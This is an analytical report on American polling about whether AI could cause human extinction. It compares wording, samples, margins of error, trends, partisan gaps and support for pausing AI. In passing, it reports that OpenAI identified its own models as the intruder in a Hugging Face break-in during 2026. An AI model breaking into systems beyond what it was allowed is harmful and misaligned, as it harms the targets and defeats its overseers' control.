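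These questions measure which of several serious threats people rank first, so the 4% doesn't show the overall level of worry about AI. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% from AI and 12% from nuclear war will choose nuclear war and won't be counted in AI's total.

### Adults and voters

The Argument surveyed registered voters, who are older on average than the adult population. In 2023, YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. A sample of voters should therefore show a little less concern than a sample of all adults.

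The Argument's figure of 27% for registered voters can't be much lower than the figure for all adults. If a quarter of adults are not registered, and they are ten percentage points more likely than registered voters to expect extinction, the figure for all adults would be 29.5%.

Differences between pollsters can easily be larger than the difference between voters and all adults. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Kestin and Soares report that 70% agreed when YouGov put the statement to 1,001 voters that July for the AI Policy Institute. Rethink Priorities put it to American adults in June and estimated agreement at 59%. The voters agreed more often, although their age would predict the opposite. The two surveys also differed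 in recruitment, answer options and statistical adjustment, which together seem to have mattered more than who was registered to vote.

### Do "how concerned" questions lead people on?

Critics raised this objection after YouGov's first poll on the subject, in April 2023. YouGov responded with its second poll, which left out the lead-in about a pause and got the same 46%. YouGov also asked first about the end of humanity in general, let people say that it was impossible for AI to cause it (10% did), and listed AI alongside eight other threats.

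The comparison isn't a clean experiment, though, because YouGov changed several things at once and used two separate samples rather than assigning people at random to one version or the other. One change could have raised the figure while another lowered it. YouGov did assign wordings at random for a question about pausing AI, and support varied only from 57% to 61%.

The reply also kept the word "concerned", which is open to a better objection. Rethink Priorities pointed out that people could take the question to be about how probable extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. A respondent who answers based on how bad extinction would be will say "very concerned" however unlikely she thinks it is.

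To separate these meanings, Rethink asked one question about likelihood and another about how much people worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI. Only 28% worried a fair amount or more, even though the question covered every kind of harm. This is good evidence that most of the 46% were not severely worried about AI from day to day. Their answers could still be sincere, since people can judge a danger to be serious and seldom think about it, as many do with nuclear war.

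A harsher criticism is that most people have no opinion on the subject and make one up when a pollster calls. The 2023 poll gives this some support. A quarter of Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity, so some people will apparently express concern about almost anything on a list. But the figure for AI was 21 points higher, and the gap between young and old was large. These differences would not be so clear if people were making up their answers.

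People can hold real opinions that change easily. Of the 15 people at the Harvard event who had heard only a little about the topic, nine gave a higher probability after about an hour of talk and discussion, and none gave a lower one. The sample is tiny, and everyone in it had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Still, the result is consistent with a public that is generally uneasy about AI but has not settled on how uneasy to be.

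### People misusing AI, or AI acting on its own

In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about misuse by humans, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. Another 12% had no opinion, and 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity.

The question measures how many people put one danger above the other, but not by how much, so a person terrified of both and slightly more terrified of misuse counts fully towards the 52%. It therefore can't quite support the conclusion of Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, that Americans are "much more worried" about misuse.

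For the same reason, the 33% does not measure how many Americans worry about autonomous AI. CBS News found that most do. The two results are consistent if many people worry about both threats but, when forced to choose, are more afraid of other people.

Misuse also seems to account for a good part of the concern about human survival. Since 73% of adults were concerned about survival and 52% were more worried about misuse, at least about a quarter must have been both, though some of those concerned about survival did not choose misuse. The danger they have in mind may be a terrorist with an AI-designed virus, which would remain a threat even if AI obeyed its users perfectly.

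The ranking may depend on how a pollster describes the dangers. In YouGov's April poll, 80% were at least somewhat concerned about a decline of human oversight in decision-making, compared with 72% about the creation of harmful weapons and 69% about help with crime. Losing oversight is a milder idea than an AI agent attacking people, and it can happen because managers find it convenient. It is also closer to what researchers mean by loss of control than hostile machines are.

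### Which comparisons are fair

The September polls by Public First and Quinnipiac are the best two to compare. Both cover American adults, use the word "could" and came after the same news. One question is about risk and the other about concern, but the results agree once people without an opinion are excluded. This agreement makes both polls more believable as measures of how many people take the danger seriously, though neither shows how many expect it to happen.

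The Argument's 27% is more useful for that, and its closest counterpart in Public First's poll is the 37% who answered "almost certain" or "significant". The gap between 27% and 63% mostly reflects the difference between the words "likely" and "moderate". The CBS News result is comparable to Quinnipiac's question about autonomous agents and doesn't belong in a list of extinction figures.

YouGov's 45% is a good baseline for measuring change because it can be compared directly with the firm's 46% from 2023, when the question was the same. Quinnipiac's 73% is 28 points higher than YouGov's figure, but leaving out people without an opinion narrows the gap to 20 points. The rest could come from the events of the summer and September, from Quinnipiac's wording ("could potentially threaten" rather than YouGov's "will cause the end"), or from how each firm finds and questions people. These two polls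 cannot separate the causes, so the gap between them does not measure how much those events increased fear of AI.

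## How American opinion on AI catastrophe has moved since 2015

Public First had no earlier result to compare with the 63%, so only other pollsters' figures can help show whether it is a rise. Most of them asked Americans about AI and human survival only once, and each worded the question differently. YouGov has asked one question with the same wording at least seven times since April 2023, so its series is much better evidence. Concern in that series had fallen ten points by the end of 2024 and had risen nearly back to its earlier level by April 2026, before the summer's break-ins.

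### The polls before 2026

The longest comparison comes from Monmouth University, which asked Americans in 2015 how worried they were that intelligent machines might someday endanger humanity's survival. 44% were worried, including 16% who were very worried, while 28% were "not too" worried and 27% were not worried at all. When Monmouth University (2023) repeated the question in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, 55% were worried. AI Impacts, a research group that lists such surveys, reports that the 2023 poll consisted of 805 telephone interviews. If the 2015 sample was about as large, chance could account for a change of roughly 6 points, so the 11-point rise was probably real.

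Over the same eight years, Americans became more worried about extinction, but Monmouth's results on AI's effects on jobs and the quality of life hardly changed, so the two attitudes can change separately.

Other pollsters asked different questions. Palmer (2019) reported a survey by HarrisX and the pollster Scott Rasmussen in which 57% of registered voters called AI a threat to the human race. In May 2023, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61% of adults saw AI as a threat to humanity's future (*Poll: 61% of Americans say AI threatens humanity's future*, 2023). In an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll, reported in Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025), 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI "will destroy humanity", and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. At least a tenth of adults therefore thought a loss of control was likely but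 did not say the same of humanity's destruction.

| Date | Pollster and sample | Question as reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | HarrisX, 1,004 registered voters | Whether AI is a threat to the human race | 57% said it is |
| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities, 2,444 adults | How likely AI is to cause extinction within 50 years | 22% at least moderately likely |
| May 2023 | Reuters/Ipsos, 4,415 adults | Agree or disagree that AI threatens humanity's future | 61% agreed |
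| July 2023 | AI Policy Institute, 1,001 voters | Whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | 70% agreed |
| October 2025 | Yahoo/YouGov, 1,770 adults | How likely it is that AI "will destroy humanity" | 53% somewhat or very likely |

### 61% in 2023 and 63% in 2026

Reuters/Ipsos and Public First got almost the same figure three years apart, which might suggest that opinion stood still. The match is even closer among people who gave an opinion. Business Insider reported that nearly three times as many people agreed with the Reuters/Ipsos statement as disagreed, so about 74% of those with an opinion agreed, the same share as in Public First's poll.

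The similarity between Reuters/Ipsos's 61% and Public First's 63% could easily be a coincidence. Reuters/Ipsos asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, and some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them. The statement also described a threat to humanity's future, which is milder than the destruction of humanity. Both features probably raised the 61%. Public First's 63% includes everyone who chose "moderate".

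Nobody has measured how large these effects are for these two questions. If the agree-or-disagree format and milder wording added ten points to the Reuters/Ipsos result, Public First's question would have produced 51% in 2023, and the 63% would be a rise of 12 points. If the "moderate" option had the larger effect, and Public First's question produced a result ten points higher than the Reuters/Ipsos one, the 2023 figure would have been 71% and worry would since have fallen.

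Such effects can be very large. Within six weeks in spring 2023, Rethink Priorities got 22%, YouGov 46% and Reuters/Ipsos 61%. Opinion can't have shifted by 39 points in that time.

The same problem affects other comparisons. The 57% from 2019, the 61% from 2023 and the 63% from 2026 come from three pollsters who asked three different questions, so the steady rise may not reflect a change in opinion. The ten-point gap between the 53% from October 2025 and Public First's 63% eleven months later could just as well come from the difference between "somewhat likely" and "moderate" as from a rise in concern.

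### YouGov's repeated question

Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* says that long-run, comparable data on opinion about AI are rare, and that most surveys cover a single moment. One exception is YouGov's question about how concerned people are that AI will end the human race.

YouGov (2023) first put the question to a very large sample on 3 April and repeated it on 20 November. The late 2024 figure comes from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, a marketing publication's summary that doesn't name the pollster. It is almost certainly from the same series, because its wording matches YouGov's and YouGov reported other results on AI from December 2024. YouGov interviewed again in March 2025, and YouGov (2025) reported a rise by June. The spring 2026 figures come from YouGov's *AI* (2026).

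To see which changes exceed chance, take two waves with results p₁ and p₂ and samples n₁ and n₂. The margin of error for the difference is

1.96 × √(d × [p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]),

where d is the design effect. YouGov's weights in the April 2026 wave give a d of 1.65, and the last column of the table applies that value to every wave.

| Interviews | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned | Change from previous wave | Change that chance could produce |
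|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% | | |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% | −3 | 2.9 |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% | −7 | 4.6 |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 adult citizens | 37% | +1 | 5.1 |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% | +6 | 5.2 |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 45% | +2 | 5.3 |

Concern fell seven points between November 2023 and December 2024, clearly more than chance would explain. The three-point fall before that and the six-point rise in spring 2025 are borderline, because YouGov publishes whole numbers and a reported rise of six could be anything from five to seven. The evidence for an overall recovery is stronger, since concern was nine points higher in April 2026 than in December 2024 and chance could produce a difference of only about five.

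The April 2026 figure is one point below the April 2023 figure, a difference that chance could easily explain. A pollster who had asked only in those two months would have reported no change.

YouGov surveyed all adults in 2023 and only adult citizens from 2025, but this can't have changed the figures much because fewer than one adult in ten is not a citizen. The share of people with no opinion, which affects the comparison a little more, was 13% in April 2023, 11% that November and 18% in April 2026. Among people with an opinion, concern fell from 53% to 48% and then rose to 54%.

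YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports another wave, from September 2026, in which 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned. If liberals are a quarter of adults, conservatives are a third, and concern among everyone else was between 45% and 55%, the national figure was between 49% and 53%.

That would be the highest level in the series, and 13 to 17 points above the low of December 2024. The rise since April 2026 would be four to eight points, which is close to the limit of what chance could produce between two samples of about 1,100, but it is probably real. If answers to Public First's question shift with events about as much as answers to YouGov's, about 55% to 59% of Americans would already have seen at least a moderate risk in April, before the break-ins and the resignation. This is a rough guess, since the same news could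 affect answers to the two questions quite differently.

### Unease about AI in general

Worry about extinction might have risen simply because Americans were becoming more negative about AI in general. Answers to repeated general questions about AI show opinion becoming more negative in some periods but not in others.

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports the longest unbroken series. Pew asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. For the latest wave, in late June, it surveyed a probability-based sample of 3,488 adults. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, jumped to 52% in 2023, and has since been 51%, 50% and 52%.

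The share who were more concerned stayed flat overall between 2023 and 2026, but it rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

Gallup's series looks more like YouGov's, with concern easing after 2023 and then returning to about its earlier level. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which presents research by Gallup and Bentley University, puts the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good at 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Pew's series shows no such dip, perhaps because Pew asks about daily life and more than a third of respondents choose the middle answer.

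The fastest rise was on YouGov's own general question, where the share expecting AI's effects on society to be negative went from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025 and 47% in June. Concern about extinction rose from 36% to 43% in the same months. In April 2026, 46% expected negative effects. Since both results come from the same respondents, one unusually gloomy sample in June 2025 could have raised both. The April 2026 results make that less likely, because a new sample gave nearly the same answers, including on specific harms. In both June 2025 and April 2026, 63% were very concerned about deepfakes, up from 58% in March 2025.

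Worry about jobs has grown more steadily than any of these. Pew found that 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In Gallup's polling, the share expecting fewer jobs over the next ten years rose from 73% to 79% in one year. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 56% to 70% between April 2025 and March 2026.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center has the best evidence about the months just before the break-ins, because it interviewed mostly the same people twice. In February and March 2026, 41.9% of respondents expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years, compared with 39.5% in June and July. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −7.2 to +2.4 points, so opinion may not have changed. Among the 1,241 people who took part both times, the average change was −1.4 points,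 which could also be due to chance.

In the same panel, opposition to new data centres near respondents' homes rose by 11.8 points, with an interval from 6.9 to 16.6. The survey could therefore detect a sizeable shift in opinion, but it found none in the overall view of AI. Interviewing ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI identified its own models as the Hugging Face intruder. If general unease rose in 2026, most of the increase probably came after the interviews ended.

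### Familiarity with AI

People who use AI often or say they know a great deal about it are more worried that it will end humanity. YouGov found in April 2023 that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In the late 2024 survey, concern was 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI and 36% overall. One argument is that as more people use AI, more see what it can do and become alarmed.

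But people who are more familiar with AI also tend to view it more favourably in other respects. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of heavy users expected a negative impact on the country, compared with 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month. In YouGov's June 2025 poll, weekly users were nearly twice as likely to expect a positive effect on society as a negative one. So people who use AI a lot tend to see both more promise and more danger in it. This may be because they take AI more seriously, while people who think it is overrated have little reason to fear it or expect much from it.

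Age also complicates the comparison between AI users and non-users. Young adults use AI more, and they were already much more worried about extinction in 2023, so part of the gap reflects age rather than AI use.

Even if familiarity does cause worry, it has not grown fast enough to explain the recovery. In Gallup's surveys, the share of Americans who called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026. If the additional 6% became as worried as the frequent users of 2023, a difference of 26 points, the national figure would rise by only 1.6 points, but YouGov's rose by nine. Familiarity also can't explain the fall between 2023 and the end of 2024, when ChatGPT was spreading and people were presumably becoming more familiar with AI.

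### Growing distrust

Growing distrust of AI is a plausible explanation for the rise in concern about extinction in spring 2025. Between March and June, the share of Americans who did not trust AI much or at all to provide accurate information rose from 43% to 50% in YouGov's polls, while concern about extinction rose six points.

Distrust explains the rest of the period less well. By April 2026, distrust of AI's accuracy was back down to 45%, but concern about extinction had not fallen with it. Distrust of AI's ability to make ethical decisions fell only from 67% to 64%. Gallup found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly in 2026, down from 31% the year before. But trust was even lower in 2023 and 2024, and fear of extinction was at its lowest at the end of 2024, when it should have been higher if distrust of companies were driving it.

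Distrust may still affect how people respond to a warning. Someone who already doubts that companies will behave responsibly has less reason to assume they will fix a dangerous fault, and the break-ins gave such people a concrete example.

### News events

News explains the timing of most of the changes. The 46% in YouGov's April 2023 poll came during a public debate about pausing AI development, and concern declined as that debate faded. In Britain, YouGov has asked for longer about the most likely causes of human extinction. Only 5% chose robots or AI in 2016. YouGov (2023) found that the share had suddenly risen by 10 points after six years of tracking, in a year when senior figures in the field warned publicly that AI could cause extinction. ChatGPT was spreading at the same time, so the warnings may not account for the whole rise, but news explains a sudden jump better than a slow growth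 in distrust does.

Neither the rise in spring 2025 nor Monmouth's increase between 2015 and January 2023 has an equally obvious trigger. Monmouth's increase came before the best-known warnings. It may reflect the release of ChatGPT, since 60% of Monmouth's respondents had already heard of it or similar systems, or it may have grown gradually over the eight years.

The evidence for an effect is stronger for September 2026. General attitudes were flat until at least mid-July, the break-ins and warnings followed, and the YouGov and Public First results in September were both high. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on interviews from 18 to 21 September, reports a rapid increase in concern about AI more broadly. The size of the effect on fear of extinction is uncertain, but it was probably between four and eight points on YouGov's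 question. Several of those points could have come from the July break-ins alone.

### Has the September level lasted?

The Quinnipiac University Poll published on 30 September suggests that worry was still high two weeks after Public First's interviews, although Quinnipiac had not asked its question about human survival before. No pollster appears to have published a new result on extinction since then. In November YouGov asked *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026), but that question is a poor substitute because worry about extinction can change while views of AI's everyday effects stay the same, as Monmouth found between 2015 and 2023.

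The April 2023 peak is the only guide to how quickly such worry fades. Concern had dropped by just three points after seven months and by ten after about twenty months. If the worry of September 2026 fades at the same pace, most of it would remain at the end of the year, and a single poll of 1,100 people would be too small to detect the decline.

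## How Republicans and Democrats compare

In the Public First poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Donald Trump's voters saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Press reports stressed the similarity between the two groups. Landymore called the difference "only slight variation", and The Express Tribune described concern "across political, gender and age groups". Three years earlier, Trump's voters were the more worried group, so the similarity may not be stable.

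### Is ten points more than chance?

The reports don't give the number of Harris and Trump voters in the sample. About 650 of each is a reasonable guess for 2,064 adults, because each candidate won the votes of nearly three in ten adults and people who skip elections also tend to skip surveys. With a design effect of 1.5, the margin of error for the difference between the two groups is

1.96 × √(1.5 × [0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4] / 650) = 0.063, or about 6 points.

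The ten-point gap is probably real, and its true size is somewhere between 4 and 16 points. This conclusion doesn't depend much on the guesses about group size and the design effect, because chance could explain the gap only if each group had fewer than about 260 people or the design effect were close to 4.

The whole difference comes from the middle of the scale. Landymore reports an even split on "almost certain", so about 17% of each group gave that answer, which leaves 53% of Harris voters and 43% of Trump voters who chose "significant" or "moderate". With groups of this size, a true difference of up to 5 points on "almost certain" could have gone unnoticed. Both groups presumably also include careless respondents who click the first option, which would make the groups look more alike on that answer.

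By a rough estimate, 60% of respondents who voted for neither candidate also saw at least a moderate risk. If 63% of the full sample did, that is about 1,300 people. Subtracting the 455 Harris voters and 390 Trump voters among them leaves about 455 of the remaining 764 respondents. On these assumptions, Trump voters were about as worried as people who voted for neither candidate, and Harris voters were more worried than either group.

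### Vote, party and ideology

How pollsters group people politically can affect poll results. AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), from a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, breaks down the same answers by party and by 2024 vote. Only 70% of Harris voters called themselves Democrats, and 25% independents. Among Trump voters, 68% called themselves Republicans and 28% independents.

AIPI asked these people whether they agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI systems and that Congress should address it. 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans agreed, a difference that chance could explain. When respondents were grouped by their 2024 vote instead, the figures were 89% and 80%, which is probably a real difference. An analyst could therefore report either no clear gap or a modest one from the same interviews, depending on the grouping.

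Polls define "Republican" and "Democrat" differently. Pew Research Center and the Annenberg Public Policy Center count independents who lean towards a party as members of it, which left Annenberg with only 157 independents out of 1,320 people. CBS News counted leaners as independents, who were the largest of its three groups.

Grouping people by ideology often produces wider gaps than grouping them by party because it leaves moderates out of both groups. In CBS News's May poll, Democrats were 18 points more likely than Republicans to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, while liberals were 22 points more likely than conservatives. So a 17-point gap by ideology and a 10-point gap by vote may reflect much the same division of opinion.

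### The order in 2023

A Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023 found the opposite pattern. Business Insider reported that 70% of people who had voted for Trump in 2020 agreed that AI threatens humanity's future, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's voters. Public First found the same two percentages, but with the sides reversed. The exact match is a coincidence, since the polls asked different questions and Trump's 2020 and 2024 voters were not all the same people.

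YouGov's repeated question about AI ending humanity provides a better comparison. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. In September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were. Even if YouGov interviewed only 300 liberals in September, chance could account for only about 9 points of the 19-point rise among them.

YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect* reports that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned when asked about any technology in February and March 2026. So Democrats were probably already more worried than Republicans before the summer's break-ins and Coxon's resignation.

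| Date | Pollster | Grouped by | Question | Democratic or liberal side | Republican or conservative side | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Reuters/Ipsos | 2020 vote | AI threatens humanity's future | 60% | 70% | −10 |
| 2023 | YouGov | Ideology | Concern that AI will end humanity | 42% | 45% | −3 |
| February–March 2026 | YouGov | Party | Concern that a technology will end humanity | 46% | 37% | +9 |
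| 13–15 September 2026 | Public First | 2024 vote | At least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity | 70% | 60% | +10 |
| September 2026 | YouGov | Ideology | Concern that AI will end humanity | 61% | 44% | +17 |

Only the two YouGov rows on AI use the same question and grouping. The other rows show a change in the same direction, but the sizes of their gaps are not comparable.

### General attitudes crossed over too

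Polls on AI in general show the same shift and help to date it. In 2023, Pew found that 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. By June 2025 the parties were about level, with Republicans at 50% and Democrats at 51%, according to Pew text reposted by the news blog prorevnews (2026). The Democratic figure was 31% in 2021, so most of its increase came while Biden was president.

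Surveys by Rutgers University's National AI Opinion Monitor show that Democrats and Republicans have switched places on whether they are confident in AI to act in the public interest. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that by August 2026 the figures were 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans. Overall confidence barely changed, and stood at 46%.

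The Rutgers surveys had large samples, with 4,767 people in the earlier one and 5,154 in the later one, so chance is unlikely to explain the trend. The respondents came from an online marketplace for survey participants, so they were not a random sample. A change in who signs up could distort the trend, but it would have to make both the Democrats in the sample gloomier and the Republicans more hopeful. The question is a more serious limitation here, because a person can be confident that AI will mostly serve the public and still see a moderate risk of catastrophe.

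During 2026 the parties also drew apart on the speed of AI development. In a poll from 29 May to 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In July, YouGov's figures were 68% and 56%. An AP-NORC poll in October found about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans held this view, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The gap grew from 5 points to 12 and then to about 25. Part of the last increase may come from the change of pollster, particularly because about one in ten people in YouGov's July poll gave no opinion, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave one. The national figure barely changed between the July and October polls, from 63% to 64%.

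In a YouGov poll from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious, the widest gap between the parties on a related question that autumn.

### Agreement, convergence or separation

If the parties mostly agree, the gap between them should stay small, Democrats should be more worried in some polls and Republicans in others, and alarming news should make both more worried. Some evidence supports this. AIPI found that 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans thought companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. But a gap has little room to appear when more than four in five people in each party agree.

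*Study Report*, by Travis M., describes an October 2025 study for the website Clearer Thinking that also seems to show agreement across political lines. The researchers asked 403 Americans about 16 possible problems with AI, including superintelligence. Political leaning did not predict people's overall concern. Conservatives were slightly less concerned about inequality and discrimination, but no different on the other 14 problems. Travis M. concluded that concern about AI had not yet been politicised.

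However, the study could easily have missed a gap like Public First's. If 70% of one group and 60% of another group of equal size give the same answer, the correlation between group and answer is only about 0.10. Chance alone can produce a correlation that large in a sample of 403, and the researchers reported correlations with individual problems only if they were above 0.15. The result is consistent with either no gap between the parties in late 2025 or a ten-point gap.

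In Pew's surveys, Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats, but the gap had closed by June 2025. In 2026, Democrats became more worried than Republicans on nearly every measure, so the parties no longer appear to be converging.

The evidence best fits a pattern in which Republicans' and Democrats' levels of concern crossed and are now moving apart. Results from several pollsters support this for general attitudes to AI, where the crossing probably happened during 2025. The evidence is weaker for extinction because only YouGov repeated its question with a breakdown by ideology, and those figures are available only for 2023 and September 2026. If the gap keeps growing, a repeat of Public First's question in 2027 should find Harris and Trump voters more than ten points apart. A gap of less than five points would be good evidence that the two groups are converging instead.

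Public First's September poll broadly found that most Republicans and most Democrats take the risk of extinction seriously, despite dividing along party lines.

### Why did the parties change places?

Gender explains only about a third of the gap in concern between Harris and Trump voters. Women are more worried about AI than men and more likely to vote Democratic. In AIPI's June poll, 65% of women and 47% of men were more concerned than excited, and women made up 61% of Harris voters and 45% of Trump voters. Multiplying the 16-point difference in the share of women by the 18-point difference in concern gives about 3 points of the 9-point gap. Gender also can't explain why the order reversed, since women already leaned Democratic in 2023.

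In the 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 32% of evangelical Christians strongly agreed that AI was dangerous, compared with 24% of other respondents. Religion may help to explain why Trump's voters were more worried then, but it also does not easily explain the change since, because evangelicals did not leave the Republican Party in the following three years.

Differences in AI use don't explain the results much better. In Annenberg's summer survey, 33% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans had used AI many times or almost daily in the past month. In a March poll, 28% of very conservative people used AI regularly, compared with 18% of very liberal people (YouGov, 2026). But YouGov found in 2023 that frequent users were the most worried about extinction, so this difference should have made conservatives more worried than liberals.

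Attention to the news may explain a little of the gap between the parties. Annenberg found that 48% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans had heard a great deal or a lot about AI. If people who had heard that much were 20 points more likely to see a serious danger, this 12-point difference would produce a gap of about 2 points.

Democrats also have more complaints about AI that are unrelated to extinction. In the same survey, 66% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on jobs, while 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected a negative effect on the environment. People who dislike AI for those reasons may give gloomier answers to any question about it. Travis M. found some support for this, since people who worried about one of the 16 problems tended to worry about the others, and a single general level of concern explained about half of the variation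 in their answers. This could well be part of the explanation, but it doesn't explain why Democrats came to dislike AI more.

### Trump and the AI industry

Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, between the Rutgers surveys of late 2024 and August 2026. His administration has promoted the AI industry and removed earlier federal oversight. The Washington Times (2026) links this to a partisan split in the Axios Harris Poll, an annual survey of corporate reputations. Republicans and Democrats viewed AI companies about equally in 2024 but very differently in 2026. Axios (2026) reports that 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats had become more positive about AI over the past year.

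Republicans may be following Trump's lead on AI in particular, or people may trust the government more when their own party runs it, and worry less about dangers it is supposed to control.

Polling on subjects other than AI strongly supports the second version. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) found that Republicans' trust in federal agencies rose from 26% to 49% between 2024 and 2026, while Democrats' trust fell from 72% to 41%. The partisan gap in confidence in AI also reversed over about the same period, but the shifts were at most half as large. In May, 52% of Republicans but only 20% of Democrats told CBS News that government policy would ensure appropriate uses of AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) also reports that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI.

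This would also explain why worry about extinction rose among liberals but stayed the same among conservatives. Liberals heard alarming news while a government they distrusted was in charge. The same news may have raised conservatives' worry, but their trust in the government could have lowered it by about as much. No pollster has tested this directly.

There is more evidence against the idea that Republicans are following Trump specifically. Republicans' opposition to new data centres near their homes rose from 39% to 54% between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys, even though the administration wants more AI infrastructure. Democrats' opposition rose by almost as much, from 57% to 69%. Rutgers found that 57% of Republicans still wanted strict regulation of AI, close to the 62% of Democrats. In October, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, according to Fortune. If about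 40% of adults are Republicans or lean Republican, at least one in six of that group must have disapproved, even if every other adult did.

Opinion of Anthropic is harder to interpret. The company angered the Trump administration early in 2026 by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its technology for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, yet the Axios Harris Poll found only a one-point difference between Republicans' and Democrats' ratings of its reputation. Republicans had become warmer towards AI in general, so they might have rated Anthropic higher if Trump had not criticized it. Anthropic also ranked 15th among 100 companies, which is hard to reconcile with The Washington Times's claim that Democrats have "almost no favorable view" of AI companies.

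AIPI's June poll comes closest to showing how party control affects answers about AI. When asked about tests of new AI models that the federal government was already arranging with companies, 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported them. When asked to choose between relying mostly on companies' own tests and creating a formal government review like the one for new drugs, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans chose the government review. The questions differ in other ways, and 2024 Trump and Harris voters supported the tests in the first question at almost the same rate (61% and 60%). Still, Democrats seem to have been less enthusiastic about safety testing when it was clearly the work of Trump's government.

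If Democrats are more worried mainly because of who controls the government, the gap should shrink or reverse under a Democratic president. It would probably persist under either party if it comes from Democrats' concerns about jobs or the environment.

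## What Americans mean by pausing or slowing AI

Public First also asked people to choose between two statements. The first was that AI is already "good enough" and development should be paused to reduce the risks. The second was that development should continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. The Express Tribune reports that 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue, which leaves about a fifth who chose neither.

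Harris voters preferred a pause by 58% to 28%, and Trump voters by 44% to 40%, according to Landymore. If the sample included about 650 Trump voters, the margin of error for the four-point lead among them is about 9 points, so more of them may want to continue than to pause. The 14-point difference between the two groups in support for a pause is unlikely to be chance, since its margin of error is about 7 points.

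On the same assumptions, about 43% of the people who voted for neither candidate wanted a pause, 26% wanted to continue and 31% chose neither option. Only about 15% of Harris and Trump voters chose neither option, so people who don't vote probably make up a good part of the undecided fifth.

### Two statements, each with a reason

Each of Public First's statements combined a policy with a reason, and the pause statement also included a judgement about how good AI is. Someone who wants a pause because chatbots still make too many mistakes would not call AI "good enough". Someone who wants to continue only because China will do so anyway may not expect great benefits. Respondents with views like these had to pick the closest statement or choose neither.

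The poll had no statement for people who want AI companies to continue more slowly. The Express Tribune nevertheless described the result as greater support for "slowing AI development", which is a different policy from a pause.

One advantage of giving a reason for each side is that respondents hear an argument against a pause as well as one for it. Pollsters who describe a pause and ask only whether people support it tend to find much higher support. In the summer of 2025, the survey firm Verasight asked about a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% were in favour, 16% against and 17% not sure. The question opened by attributing the idea to "some experts" and included no argument against it.

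Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, got a similar result in September 2026 when it asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposed bill to pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported the bill, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it. The results came out the day after Coxon's resignation, so almost all the interviews must have taken place before it. Large majorities were therefore willing to endorse a pause before that week's warnings.

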